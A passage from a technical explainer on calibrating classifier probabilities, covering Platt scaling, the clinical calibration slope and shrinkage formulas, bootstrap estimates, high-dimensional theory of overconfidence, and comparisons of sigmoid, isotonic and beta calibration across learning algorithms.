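The held-out loss is unbiased for any a and b fixed in advance. But the fit picks the pair with the lowest loss, and because the losses are noisy, that lowest value is usually a little too low. The effect is small because the fit chooses only two numbers. *De kunst van het voorspellen* ("The art of predicting"; van Houwelingen, 1991) explains a rule from the statistician Akaike that fitting k free numbers on n cases makes the average log loss look better than it is by about k/n. With 200 held-out patients, this is 0.01 for two numbers and would be 0.105 for a model with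 20 features and an intercept.

Van Houwelingen checked the rule on 1,310 babies born early or underweight. A model with two features and an intercept had a training log loss of 0.5356. Adding 3/1310 gives 0.5379, close to the 0.5382 from leave-one-out cross-validation. He wrote that a scale factor fitted on held-out data strictly needs validation on more data, but he was willing to trust it because it comes from such a simple regression.

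The argument also requires that nobody has used the held-out outcomes to build the classifier. If researchers use these outcomes to choose the features, the penalty or the best of several models, f depends on them and the same bias returns, usually in a weaker form.

### A worked example

A model gives each patient a probability of either 95% or 5%, with equal numbers of each. The more likely outcome occurs in 95% of the training patients but in only 85% of the held-out patients, and the errors are equally common on both sides. The scores are ln 19 = 2.944 and −2.944. On the held-out data the best probabilities are 85% and 15%, whose logits are 1.735 and −1.735. The slope and intercept must therefore satisfy

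2.944a + b = 1.735 and −2.944a + b = −1.735,

so b = 0 and a = 1.735/2.944 = 0.59. A fit on the training patients would have given a slope of 1.

| | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| More likely outcome occurs | 95% | 85% |
| Fitted slope | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Log loss with a slope of 1 | 0.199 | 0.493 |
| Log loss with a slope of 0.59 | 0.249 | 0.423 |

If the same model gives a later patient a probability of 70%, the logit is 0.847. Scaling reduces it to 0.50, which lowers the probability to 62%. No held-out patient had a logit near 0.847, so the 62% depends on the assumption that moderate logits are too large by the same factor as extreme ones.

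The number of held-out patients determines how precise the slope is. Its variance comes from the inverse of the matrix H that Newton's method uses:

variance of a = Σwᵢ / (Σwᵢ · Σwᵢsᵢ² − (Σwᵢsᵢ)²), with wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

*Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* uses the same formula to plan studies. In the example, every wᵢ is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and Σwᵢsᵢ is zero by symmetry. With 100 held-out patients, the slope's standard error is 0.095, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.78. With 1,000 patients, the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.65. With 42 patients, as in the poisoning study, the standard error would be about 0.15.

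Scaling corrects the average excess in the size of the scores, but not errors that differ between patients. Suppose the held-out patients in the example belong to two equally large groups, and the more likely outcome occurs in 95% of the first group and 75% of the second. The average is still 85%, so the slope is still 0.59 and the patients on the upper side all get 85%. That is 10 points too high for the second group and 10 points too low for the first, whose probabilities were exactly right before scaling.

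Refitting also leaves wrong rankings in place, because a positive slope preserves the order of the scores. If a harmless feature happened to be common among the training patients who had the outcome, the model will rank new patients with this feature above others whose real risk is greater.

### The calibration slope in medical statistics

Medical statisticians call the slope fitted on new patients the calibration slope. To estimate it, they take the logit of each predicted risk and fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on those logits. This is Platt scaling applied to a score that is already a logit. Cox proposed the method in 1958, four decades before Platt's chapter, according to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*.

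The name "calibration slope" can mislead, because a slope of 1 is compatible with badly wrong probabilities. If every logit is too high by 1, the slope is still 1, and the error appears only in the intercept, which is −1. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) reviewed 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

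In 1990 van Houwelingen and Le Cessie looked for ways to estimate the slope without a separate set of patients. *Cross Validation Calibration Based Shrinkage* (Vach, 2001) explains why the shrinkage factors from their cross-validation method tend to be below 1. In van Houwelingen's account of the logistic version, each patient gets a score from a model fitted to all the others, and a logistic regression of the outcomes on these scores gives the slope. He adds that the intercept must also be re-estimated. This is Platt scaling on leave-one-out scores, described eight years before Platt's chapter.

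They also gave a formula that needs only the training fit:

estimated slope = 1 − Q/LR.

LR, the likelihood ratio statistic, is twice the amount by which the model reduces total training log loss compared with a model that gives every patient the average risk. Pure noise features also reduce the training loss, each adding about 1 to LR on average. For a model with 7 coefficients and an LR of 67, chance alone would therefore produce about 7 of the 67, and the formula gives 60/67 = 0.90.

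A simplified calculation shows why this ratio is the right factor. If each coefficient is measured in units of its standard error, random error adds about 1 to each squared estimate. The squared estimates therefore sum to about T + Q, where T is the sum of the squared true values, and this total is also roughly LR. Multiplying all the estimates by c gives an expected squared error of (1 − c)²T + c²Q, where the first term comes from shrinking the true values and the second from the remaining noise. This error is smallest at c = T/(T + Q), or about (LR − Q)/LR.

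Van Houwelingen compared the formula with results on other patients, using two models for the survival of women with advanced ovarian cancer. (Their scores are logarithms of the death rate, not logits, but the slope has the same meaning.)

| Model | Coefficients | LR | Slope from the formula | Slope in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 7 | 67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Danish | 6 | 103.3 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

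The model with the better formula value did much worse abroad. The formula covers only random error in the coefficients, so it doesn't account for differences between two groups of patients.

The formula also fails if Q leaves out features that the researchers tried and dropped. In a study of kidney transplants, van Houwelingen's colleagues reduced a large model step by step and tested the result on patients they had set aside. The slope on those patients was 0.64, lower than the formula gave for the final model. Van Houwelingen concluded that the reduced model behaved more like the large one, with all its coefficients, and that dropping features had simplified the description without improving the predictions.

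### Estimating the slope with the bootstrap

The bootstrap is an alternative that repeats the whole model-building process. A program draws n patients at random with replacement from the original n, so some appear several times and others not at all. It builds a model on this sample and computes the model's calibration slope on the original n patients. The average slope over several hundred repetitions estimates the slope for new patients. The original data stand in for the population and the resample for the training data, although each resample contains about 63% of the original patients.

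Software often reports an "optimism-corrected" slope. For each bootstrap model, it subtracts the slope on the original patients from the slope on the model's own sample, then subtracts the average difference from the apparent slope. In unpenalised logistic regression, a model's slope on its own sample is always 1, by the proof above, so the corrected slope is the average slope of the bootstrap models on the original patients.

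*Preoperative differentiation of retroperitoneal ganglioneuroma and schwannoma using an ultrasonography-based multivariable model* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an ultrasound-based logistic regression with six features that tells two kinds of benign tumour apart. The study had 74 patients, 25 of them with the less common tumour. The apparent calibration slope, measured on the data used to fit the model, was 1.000, and the apparent intercept was 0.000. Correction with 2,000 bootstrap samples gave a slope of 0.442 and an intercept of 0.040, which turn a stated 95% into 79% and a stated 5% into 22%.

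The ranking of the scores was affected far less than their size. After correction, the AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.930, while the Brier score rose from 0.068 to 0.101. Five-fold cross-fitting of a six-variable version gave a similar calibration slope, 0.483. Zheng and colleagues recommend shrinking and recalibrating the model before anyone uses it elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues corrected their poisoning model by multiplying its coefficients by the held-out slope of 0.547 and estimating a new intercept. This used all 42 held-out patients, so none were left to check the corrected model.

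### How accurate the estimates are

Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, tested the formula and the bootstrap in simulations where the correct answer was known. They generated 15,000 scenarios with correlated features and 15,000 with uncorrelated ones. Each scenario had 1 to 30 features that the model could use and 1 to 30 others that affected the outcome but were missing from the model. The training sets had 100 to 5,000 patients, and the outcome rate ranged from roughly 5% to 95%.

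For each scenario they simulated 250 training sets and fitted an unpenalised logistic regression to each. They estimated the slope with the formula and with 200 bootstrap samples, and measured the true slope on a million simulated patients. They removed extreme scenarios, such as those where the models failed to converge, which left 14,156 scenarios with correlated features.

The bootstrap was much closer on average, with a median absolute bias of 0.007 compared with 0.032 for the formula. The formula's error depended on the AUC that a model with the same features would reach with unlimited training data. In the table, a positive bias means the estimated slope was too high and would leave the probabilities too extreme.

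| AUC with unlimited data | Median bias of the formula | Median bias of the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55–0.60 | −0.150 | 0.001 |
| 0.60–0.65 | −0.081 | 0.005 |
| 0.65–0.70 | −0.034 | 0.006 |
| 0.70–0.75 | −0.002 | 0.007 |
| 0.75–0.80 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 0.075 | −0.002 |

The formula's results changed from too low to too high at an AUC of about 0.73, though Pate and colleagues warn that this threshold probably depends on how they generated the data. The near-separation that Liang and colleagues observed is a plausible cause of the error at high AUCs, because the formula relies on approximations that fail when some fitted logits become huge.

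Pate and colleagues also drew repeated samples from the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients in Boston, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury in their first 24 hours. They built models on each sample and measured each model's slope on all the patients.

| Features | Patients in the sample | Slope on all patients | Formula | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
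| 10 | 250 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 500 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The bootstrap compares less well with the formula here than in the simulation. In six of the eight rows, the formula's average was closer to the slope on all patients. With 20 features the formula was also too high, although the simulation suggests it should be slightly too low at an AUC of about 0.70, which is what models on the full data had. The bootstrap overestimated the slope in every row, as it did in an additional simulation by Pate and colleagues when the AUC was low and the model needed a lot of shrinkage. They still recommend the bootstrap over the formula, and the much larger set of simulated scenarios supports that choice, but neither method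 is dependable for a model with many features and few patients.

The estimates also vary between samples, which averages don't show. With 10 features and 100 patients, the bootstrap estimate minus the formula's estimate for the same sample ranged from −0.22 to 1.01 in the middle 95% of samples. With 1,000 patients, it ranged from 0 to 0.07. Pate and colleagues also looked at six simulated scenarios in which the bootstrap estimate was accurate on average to within 0.01. The slope the models needed varied more between training sets than the bootstrap estimate did, so the estimate was often wrong for a particular training set.

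Pate and colleagues also recall van Houwelingen's observation that the estimated slope and the slope needed tend to move in opposite directions. For example, if chance makes the coefficients too large in one training set, the model needs more shrinkage, but its LR is also larger, so the formula gives a slope closer to 1. In van Houwelingen's simulation of linear regression with 50 cases and four features, shrinking by the formula gave better predictions than no shrinkage in only 62% of 500 data sets.

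Training on more patients reduces both the need for shrinkage and the variation. A widely used rule sets the sample size so that the formula gives a slope of 0.9. In the simulations by Pate and colleagues, models trained on that many patients needed an average slope of about 0.81 when the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. A newer method simulates data sets of different sizes until the average slope reaches the target, and came close to 0.9 at nearly every AUC. For a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, from 23 features with an expected AUC of 0.85, the rule gives a sample size of 2,157 women and the simulation method gives 2,985. Even with the larger number, the slope varied considerably between simulated training sets, so an average of 0.9 does not guarantee 0.9 in any one study.

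## What the held-out scale measures in a classifier with many features

The clinical models needed slopes well below 1 when they had many features and few patients. A slope of 0.6 might mean that every coefficient is too large by the same factor, or that the model puts too much weight on some features and too little on others. The slope alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and nobody knows the true coefficients of a clinical model. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, studied a mathematical model with known true coefficients and derived the slope that Platt scaling approaches as the held-out set grows.

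### Two weight vectors and the angle between them

In the model, each case has d features that follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The case's true score is t = w*·x, the sum of its features x weighted by a true weight vector w*. The probability that the case is positive depends only on t, through a curve called a link function. Two examples are the sigmoid and the probit curve Φ(z), which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

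Training on n cases produces a learned weight vector ŵ, and the classifier's score is s = ŵ·x. Two numbers describe how ŵ differs from w*:

- The length ‖ŵ‖ is the standard deviation of the score s across cases. Li and Sur scale w* so that the true score t has a standard deviation of 1.
- The angle θ between ŵ and w* measures the error in direction. Its cosine is the correlation between s and t. If cos θ = 1, the classifier ranks cases exactly as the true score does, and if cos θ = 0, its ranking is worthless.

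### Deriving the slope

The classifier's score only partly determines the true score. Because s and t are weighted sums of the same normal features, they are jointly normal, and among all cases with the score s,

t = cos θ · s/‖ŵ‖ + sin θ · Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable that is independent of s. The first term is regression toward the mean: a case whose score is two standard deviations above average has a true score only 2 cos θ standard deviations above average. The second term is the part of the true score that s does not determine.

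The share of positives among cases with the score s is therefore the average of the true probability over Z. Suppose that the link is Φ(k·t + h), with a link constant k and an offset h. The average then has the form of the average of Φ(μ + τZ), with μ = k cos θ · s/‖ŵ‖ + h and τ = k sin θ. Φ(μ + τZ) is the probability that another standard normal variable W falls below μ + τZ, or equivalently that W − τZ falls below μ. Since W − τZ is normal with variance 1 + τ², the average is Φ(μ/√(1 + τ²)), so

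P(positive | s) = Φ((k cos θ · s/‖ŵ‖ + h) / √(1 + k² sin²θ)).

This equals the link applied to a·s + b, with

a = cos θ / (‖ŵ‖ · √(1 + k² sin²θ)) and b = (h/k) · (1/√(1 + k² sin²θ) − 1).

Platt scaling here uses the true link, Φ, instead of the sigmoid used elsewhere in the literature. The difference is small, because sigmoid(z) and Φ(0.627z) are never more than 2 percentage points apart.

For example, if cos θ = 0.8, ‖ŵ‖ = 2, k = 1 and h = 0, then sin²θ = 0.36 and the slope is 0.8/(2 × √1.36) = 0.34. Scaling then lowers the probability for a score of 2 from Φ(2), or 98%, to Φ(0.69), or 75%.

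The 75% is correct for the group of cases with s = 2, but not for each case in it. The true scores in this group have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so a case one standard deviation above the mean has a true probability of 92%, and a case one standard deviation below has 58%.

### Weights that are too long and weights that point the wrong way

The slope is the product of a length factor, 1/‖ŵ‖, and a direction factor, cos θ/√(1 + k² sin²θ). In the example, these are 0.5 and 0.69. The table shows how each factor affects average confidence and accuracy.

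| Weights | Slope | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 85% | 69% |
| Learned, corrected for length only | 0.5 | 75% | 69% |
| Learned, corrected for length and direction | 0.34 | 69% | 69% |
| True | 1 | 75% | 75% |

Correcting the length gives the learned weights the same average confidence as the true weights, but not the same accuracy. The direction factor then lowers the confidence to match the learned weights' accuracy. Recovering the 6 percentage points of accuracy lost to the wrong direction requires better training, because a positive slope doesn't change the order of the cases or, with b = 0, the predicted classes.

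Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved a similar result for a different model, in which the two classes are equally common and the features are normal within each class, with the same covariance. The score is then also normal within each class, with equal variances, as Hastie and Tibshirani assumed for support vector machines, so the sigmoid is exact. The right slope is

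a = ‖w*‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖,

where w* now holds the weights of the true logit and can have any length. With this slope the calibration error is zero. The refinement loss depends only on ‖w*‖ cos θ, which scaling leaves unchanged. If ‖w*‖ = 2, ‖ŵ‖ = 4 and cos θ = 0.8, the slope is 0.4. The error rate is 21% with or without scaling, compared with 16% for the true weights. When one class is more common, the correction also needs an intercept.

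This slope explains the factor T/(T + Q) behind van Houwelingen's shrinkage formula, where T is the sum of the squared true coefficients and Q is the sum of the squared random errors, both in units of the standard error. When there are many features, nearly all of the random error is at right angles to the true weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of ŵ is T + Q. The ratio of the true length to the learned length and cos θ are then both √(T/(T + Q)), and their product is T/(T + Q). In this simplified setting, a slope of 0.9 is the product of a length factor and a direction factor of about 0.95 each, so half of the shrinkage (on a log scale) compensates for the error in direction, which rescaling cannot remove.

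The split also affects how strong a ridge penalty should be. Berta and colleagues analysed ridge-penalised logistic regression with half as many features as training cases, on a problem where a classifier with the true weights has an error rate of 10%. Calibration error and refinement loss were lowest at different penalties, and the penalty with the lowest log loss was a compromise that minimised neither. Since rescaling can remove the calibration error afterwards, they recommend choosing the penalty for refinement alone. According to their formulas, this lowers the final log loss by 2% in this example and by up to 25% in others.

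### When Platt scaling finds the best function of the score

Many functions of the score are calibrated, including one that ignores the score and gives every case the overall share of positives. Li and Sur therefore looked for the function of s that comes closest to the true probabilities. They measured closeness with Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures that includes squared error and the expected excess log loss. The closest function is the average over Z derived above, whichever of these divergences is used, because the conditional average of the true probability given the score minimizes all of them.

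Their theorem states that Platt scaling converges to this best function. The classifier is already trained and stays fixed while the number of held-out cases grows. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The true link is a probit curve, Φ(k·t + h), with k not equal to zero.
- The features are normally distributed.
- The fit searches for a and b in a bounded region that contains the values given by the formula.

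The fitted a and b then converge in probability to the formula's values, and the scaled probabilities converge to the best ones at all scores at once. The proof first shows that the held-out log loss approaches the expected log loss, for the reason given in the clinical section. Among all functions of the score, the best one minimises that expected loss. With a probit link, the best function has the form that Platt scaling fits, so the fit can reach it. This minimum is unique because the expected loss is strictly convex.

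The second half of this argument fails if the link is not a probit curve, because Platt scaling still converges to the curve in its family with the lowest expected log loss, but that curve may not be calibrated. If the link is a sigmoid, the error is usually small because the sigmoid is very close to a probit curve. The normality condition often holds approximately, since a sum of many features can be nearly normal even if the individual features are not. Li and Sur repeated their simulations with features that were either +1 or −1, with uniformly distributed features, and with the sigmoid link replaced by a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. They report that their results remained accurate, although they have not proved the extension.

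The theorem holds for any fixed n and any fixed number of features d, but it matters most when d is large relative to n, because the angle is then large and the direction factor is well below 1. The theorem does not establish how many held-out cases are enough.

### A simulation with more features than cases

Li and Sur trained a ridge-penalised logistic regression on 1,000 simulated cases with 2,000 features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5, and the true link was sigmoid(3t + 1). With a large held-out set, Platt scaling gave a slope of 0.340 and an intercept of −0.152. The formula gives 0.299 and −0.160 when the nearest probit curve replaces the sigmoid. With only 100 held-out cases, Platt scaling failed to calibrate the classifier.

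The size of the large held-out set is unclear. The paper's text gives 20,000 cases in three places, but the caption of the calibration plot gives 2,000. The size affects how to read the 0.04 gap between the two slopes, because the standard error of the fitted slope is, by a rough calculation, about 0.007 with 20,000 cases and 0.02 with 2,000. If the caption is right, chance could explain the gap. If the text is right, most of the gap must have another cause, such as the probit approximation or an error in the angle.

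These slopes are also on a different scale from those of the clinical models. Li and Sur insert a·s + b into the true link, which multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. In the usual form, p = sigmoid(a·s + b), the fitted slope is 1.02 and the intercept 0.54, compared with 0.90 and 0.52 from the formula. The scores, read as logits, were therefore already about the right size, and the classifier mainly lacked an intercept. But the direction of the weights was poor. The reported numbers imply a cos θ of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. The ridge penalty had made the weights short enough to compensate for the bad direction, as it did in the stroke model, where the calibration slope was 1.013.

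The formula also suggests a way to calibrate without fitting a slope to held-out labels. When n and d are both large, ‖ŵ‖ cos θ can be estimated from the training data, up to its sign. In the simulation, the estimate was 0.436 and the true value was 0.453. Determining the sign requires a small number of held-out cases. With 100, Li and Sur got it wrong in 0.89% of 5,000 trials. The method also needs the covariances of the features, which can be estimated from unlabelled cases.

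### Real features with simulated labels

Li and Sur then used features from real data sets, including the outputs of pretrained neural networks for images, text and molecules. They trained a linear classifier on each set and measured ECE with no correction, with Platt scaling on 100 or 500 held-out cases, and with the angle formula.

| Features | Training cases | Number of features | Uncorrected | Platt, 100 cases | Platt, 500 cases | Angle formula |
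|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 300 | 512 | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 800 | 384 | 0.139 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| Tox21 (molecules) | 800 | 768 | 0.139 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Communities & Crime | 200 | 100 | 0.170 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Splice-junction genes | 100 | 180 | 0.126 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.021 |
| Madelon (synthetic) | 300 | 500 | 0.147 | 0.072 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
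| Average of 20 further sets | 128–9,881 | 64–19,762 | 0.143 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.026 |

The features in these experiments come from the data sets, but Li and Sur simulated the labels from a known weight vector. The CIFAR-10 row therefore does not show how well Platt scaling calibrates a classifier of real photographs. The labels follow the linear model that the theory assumes, which favours both methods. The angle formula had a further advantage because Li and Sur gave it the true angle, which nobody would know in practice, after the method for estimating the angle proved unstable on these features. The last column is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a competing result. With 500 held-out cases, Platt scaling comes close to that limit on most of the data sets.

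On 6 of the 20 further sets, ECE was higher with 500 held-out cases than with 100. More labels should improve the fit on average, but the test sets had only 600 to 1,500 cases, and ECE is noisy at that size.

In four of the six named sets, the 500 held-out cases also outnumber the training cases. Someone with 800 labelled CIFAR-10 images could train on more than 300 of them, which would reduce the angle and improve accuracy as well as calibration. The experiments don't compare training on more labels with holding them out, but cross-fitting is a way to avoid having to choose.

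### Overconfidence with ample training data

A classifier can be overconfident in this way even when it has far more training cases than features. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied unpenalised logistic regression with independent, normal features. The true probabilities follow a logistic model, so the regression has the correct form. They let n and d grow together with a fixed ratio d/n, and proved that if the ratio is small enough, the classifier is overconfident at every stated probability above one half. By symmetry, its probabilities below one half are too low.

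The gap between the stated probability and the true frequency is approximately proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of training cases roughly halves it. The average gap over all cases, which is ECE without bins, is also of order d/n. Van Houwelingen's formula gives the same rate, because the slope falls short of 1 by Q/LR and LR grows in proportion to n.

The proof uses the same averaging over Z, which Bai and colleagues worked out before Li and Sur turned it into a correction. The errors in the weights always lead to overconfidence. Each of the d estimated weights has a random error whose square is of order 1/n, so the squared errors add up to order d/n. Nearly all of this error is at right angles to w*, so it both lengthens ŵ and turns it away from w*. Both effects make the probabilities too extreme, whatever the sign of the error in each weight.

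Bai and colleagues checked the result in simulations with 100 features, between 400 and 10,000 training cases, and a true logit with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier was overconfident at every sample size, and the theoretical curves almost coincided with the simulated ones. By a rough calculation from their formulas, a stated probability of 90% is too high by about 1 percentage point with 10,000 training cases and by about 6 points with 2,000, which many analysts would consider ample for 100 features.

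Textbook statistics usually keeps the number of features d fixed while the number of cases n grows, and it does not predict this bias. In that setting, the calibration error at a given probability is random, of order 1/√n, and about equally likely to be positive or negative. A bias of order d/n exceeds this noise roughly when d is greater than √n, or 100 features for 10,000 cases.

The theorem covers only classifiers trained without a penalty. Bai and colleagues note that a ridge penalty generally reduces the calibration error if it shortens ŵ without worsening its direction too much. They add that the best penalty for accuracy may differ from the best one for calibration, a conflict that Berta and colleagues later analysed.

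To see whether the result extends to data that aren't normally distributed, Bai and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 3,072 pixel values of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. It was overconfident on 5,000 test images. A linear model of pixels is certainly wrong, and that could have caused the overconfidence. To check, they replaced the real labels with labels drawn at random from the fitted model, which made the logistic form correct, and fitted the regression again. The overconfidence became more severe, so a wrong model form cannot be its only cause.

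Overconfidence depends on the shape of the link. Bai and colleagues proved that it occurs at any stated probability above one half where the link curve bends downward, as the sigmoid does at every positive score. They also constructed a link that bends upward at small positive scores. With that link, the correctly specified classifier was underconfident, but only slightly and only for stated probabilities between 50% and 51%.

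## Which distortions a sigmoid can correct, tested on ten learning algorithms

Li and Sur's theory covers linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the features. Decision trees, naive Bayes and nearest-neighbour methods compute their scores differently, and some of their errors have a shape that no slope and intercept can correct. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) became the classic test of Platt scaling outside support vector machines (SVMs).

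### Ten algorithms on eight problems

The eight two-class problems included letter recognition, forest cover, medical data and particle physics, and the share of positive cases ranged from 3% to 53%. For each problem, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained many versions of each algorithm, such as SVMs with different kernels and neural networks of different sizes, on 4,000 cases. They fitted the sigmoid to 1,000 other cases and tested the result on at least 4,366 more. They also tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, in place of the sigmoid. Both methods took as input the algorithm's prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, not its logit.

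Five of the ten algorithms use decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Boosting adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted stumps use trees with only one question. Bagging averages trees trained on random resamples of the data. Random forests also restrict each tree to random subsets of the features.

| Algorithm | Error before calibration | Effect of calibration |
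|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, boosted stumps, SVMs | Predictions too close to the middle | Large gain, even with few held-out cases |
| Naive Bayes | Predictions too close to 0 and 1 | Large gain, but the sigmoid has the wrong shape |
| Random forests | Slightly too close to the middle on some problems | Gain with enough held-out cases |
| Nearest neighbours | Varies | Gain with enough held-out cases |
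| Single decision trees | Erratic, because small changes in the data change the tree | Isotonic regression helps somewhat, the sigmoid doesn't |
| Neural networks, bagged trees, logistic regression | Little or none | No gain on most problems, and harm with few held-out cases |

Calibration also changed which algorithms gave the best probabilities. Random forests, bagged trees and neural networks led before calibration, and boosted trees, random forests and SVMs led afterwards. Boosted trees had separated the classes well all along, but had expressed this in poorly scaled numbers. (The neural networks of 2005 were small, and much deeper ones later turned out to be overconfident.)

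A sigmoid suits boosted trees because their predictions bunch in the middle of the scale and need to be stretched outward. For example, if cases with a prediction of 0.8 are positive 95% of the time and cases at 0.2 only 5% of the time, a sigmoid with a slope of 10 and an intercept of −5 corrects both. Boosted trees showed this S-shaped pattern on seven of the eight problems. The exception was a problem where boosting overfitted so quickly that the best model stopped after four rounds.

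Random forests' predictions bunch away from 0 and 1 for another reason. A forest averages its trees' predictions, so it can give a probability of 0 only if every tree does. If 25 of 500 trees wrongly vote for the positive class, the forest gives 5%. Near 1, errors by individual trees lower the average in the same way.

Naive Bayes makes the opposite error because it treats features as independent evidence even when they repeat one another. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives an extreme example in which the same well-calibrated feature appears k times. Naive Bayes then raises the odds to the kth power, so the logit is k times too large. With three copies, a true probability of 60% becomes 77%, 80% becomes 98.5%, and 90% becomes 99.9%. The correction has to spread predictions between 98.5% and 100% over the range from 80% to 100%, so it must be steep at the ends and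 flatter in the middle. A sigmoid of the prediction has the reverse shape. It still improved naive Bayes in the 2005 test, but isotonic regression helped more once there were enough held-out cases.

### When a sigmoid is exactly right

Whether a sigmoid fits depends on how the scores are distributed within each class. Suppose, as Hastie and Tibshirani did, that the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance σ², and let the means be μ₊ for positive cases and μ₋ for negative ones. If a share π of all cases is positive, Bayes' rule gives the log odds at score s as

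ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + [(s − μ₋)² − (s − μ₊)²]/(2σ²).

When the squares are multiplied out, the two s² terms cancel and a straight line remains, with

a = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ² and b = ln(π/(1 − π)) − (μ₊² − μ₋²)/(2σ²).

Normality is sufficient for a sigmoid to be exact, but not necessary. Kull and colleagues point out that only the ratio of the two densities matters, so a sigmoid is also exact for other pairs of distributions with the same ratio. Platt's exponential densities are such a pair.

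If the variances differ, the s² terms no longer cancel, and the log odds have a quadratic term with the coefficient 1/(2σ₋²) − 1/(2σ₊²). For example, let the classes be equally common, with means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 2 for the positives and 1 for the negatives. The log odds are then

0.375s² + 1.25s − 0.32.

The probability of being positive is lowest, at 20%, when s = −1.67. It is 33% at s = −3, because the positives are more widely spread than the negatives and so make up a larger share of the cases that far out. A sigmoid always rises or always falls, so it gets the cases below −1.67 wrong whatever its slope and intercept. scikit-learn's guide warns that this can be a problem when one class is much rarer than the other, because the two variances then tend to differ.

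A sigmoid can fit skewed scores poorly even when the two classes have equal variances. Suppose the classes are equally common, and scores between 0 and 1 have density 2s among positives and 2(1 − s) among negatives. Both densities are triangular and have the same variance. The odds of being positive at score s are s/(1 − s), so the probability of being positive is s. The classifier is already perfectly calibrated, and applying any sigmoid to s makes its calibration worse.

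### Probability or logit as the input

As this example shows, Platt scaling cannot leave every probability p unchanged when it is applied to probabilities instead of logits. That would require a slope a and intercept b such that a·p + b = ln(p/(1 − p)) for all p. The right side goes to infinity as p approaches 1 and to minus infinity as p approaches 0, but the left side stays between b and a + b. With unlimited data, the best fit for the triangular example is a ≈ 5.2 and b ≈ −2.6.

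| Correct probability | After a sigmoid of the probability | After a sigmoid of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 74% | 70% |
| 80% | 83% | 80% |
| 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 99% |

The average log loss rises only from 0.500 to 0.505, but no prediction can now exceed 93%, so a doctor or bank that acts only above 95% would never act. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana saw the same effect in their well-calibrated neural networks, where the sigmoid fitted the tails badly and moved predictions away from 0 and 1. Their finding that calibration hurts neural networks is therefore partly due to the input they gave the sigmoid.

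When the score is the logit, Platt scaling can leave the probabilities unchanged by fitting a = 1 and b = 0. It also exactly corrects the naive Bayes model with k copies of a feature, using a slope of 1/k. Boosted trees need a slope above 1 on this scale.

The choice doesn't arise for an SVM, whose raw score can be any real number, but it matters for software that accepts any classifier's output. A random forest, for example, outputs probabilities. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so programs have to clip such values before fitting.

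### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues proposed a different curve for classifiers that produce probabilities. They replaced the two normal distributions with beta distributions, a family confined to the range from 0 to 1 whose members can be symmetric, skewed or piled up at the ends. If the classifier's probability is p, the log odds after calibration are

g·ln p − h·ln(1 − p) + c,

with three fitted numbers g, h and c. If g = h, the first two terms combine into g·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is Platt scaling on the logit. If g = h = 1 and c = 0, the curve leaves every probability unchanged. Different values of g and h let the correction near 0 differ from the correction near 1, which helps if a classifier is overconfident about only one class. Fitting the curve takes nothing more than a logistic regression with ln p and −ln(1 − p) as its two features.

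Their experiments covered 41 public data sets and seven classifiers, with the sigmoid applied to probabilities. Beta calibration was significantly better than the sigmoid for naive Bayes, logistic regression, a neural network and the original version of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. The two performed about equally well for SVMs and scikit-learn's version of AdaBoost. No method was significantly better than beta calibration for any classifier.

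AdaBoost shows that the distortion is not fixed by the name of the algorithm. The original version pushed its probabilities toward 0 and 1, while scikit-learn's pulled them toward the middle, as the boosted trees of 2005 had done. The log loss of the original version on three data sets shows how much the effect of calibration can vary:

| Data set | Uncalibrated | Sigmoid of the probability | Isotonic regression | Beta calibration |
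|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (208 cases) | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.486 | 0.404 |
| German credit (1,000 cases) | 0.511 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.506 |
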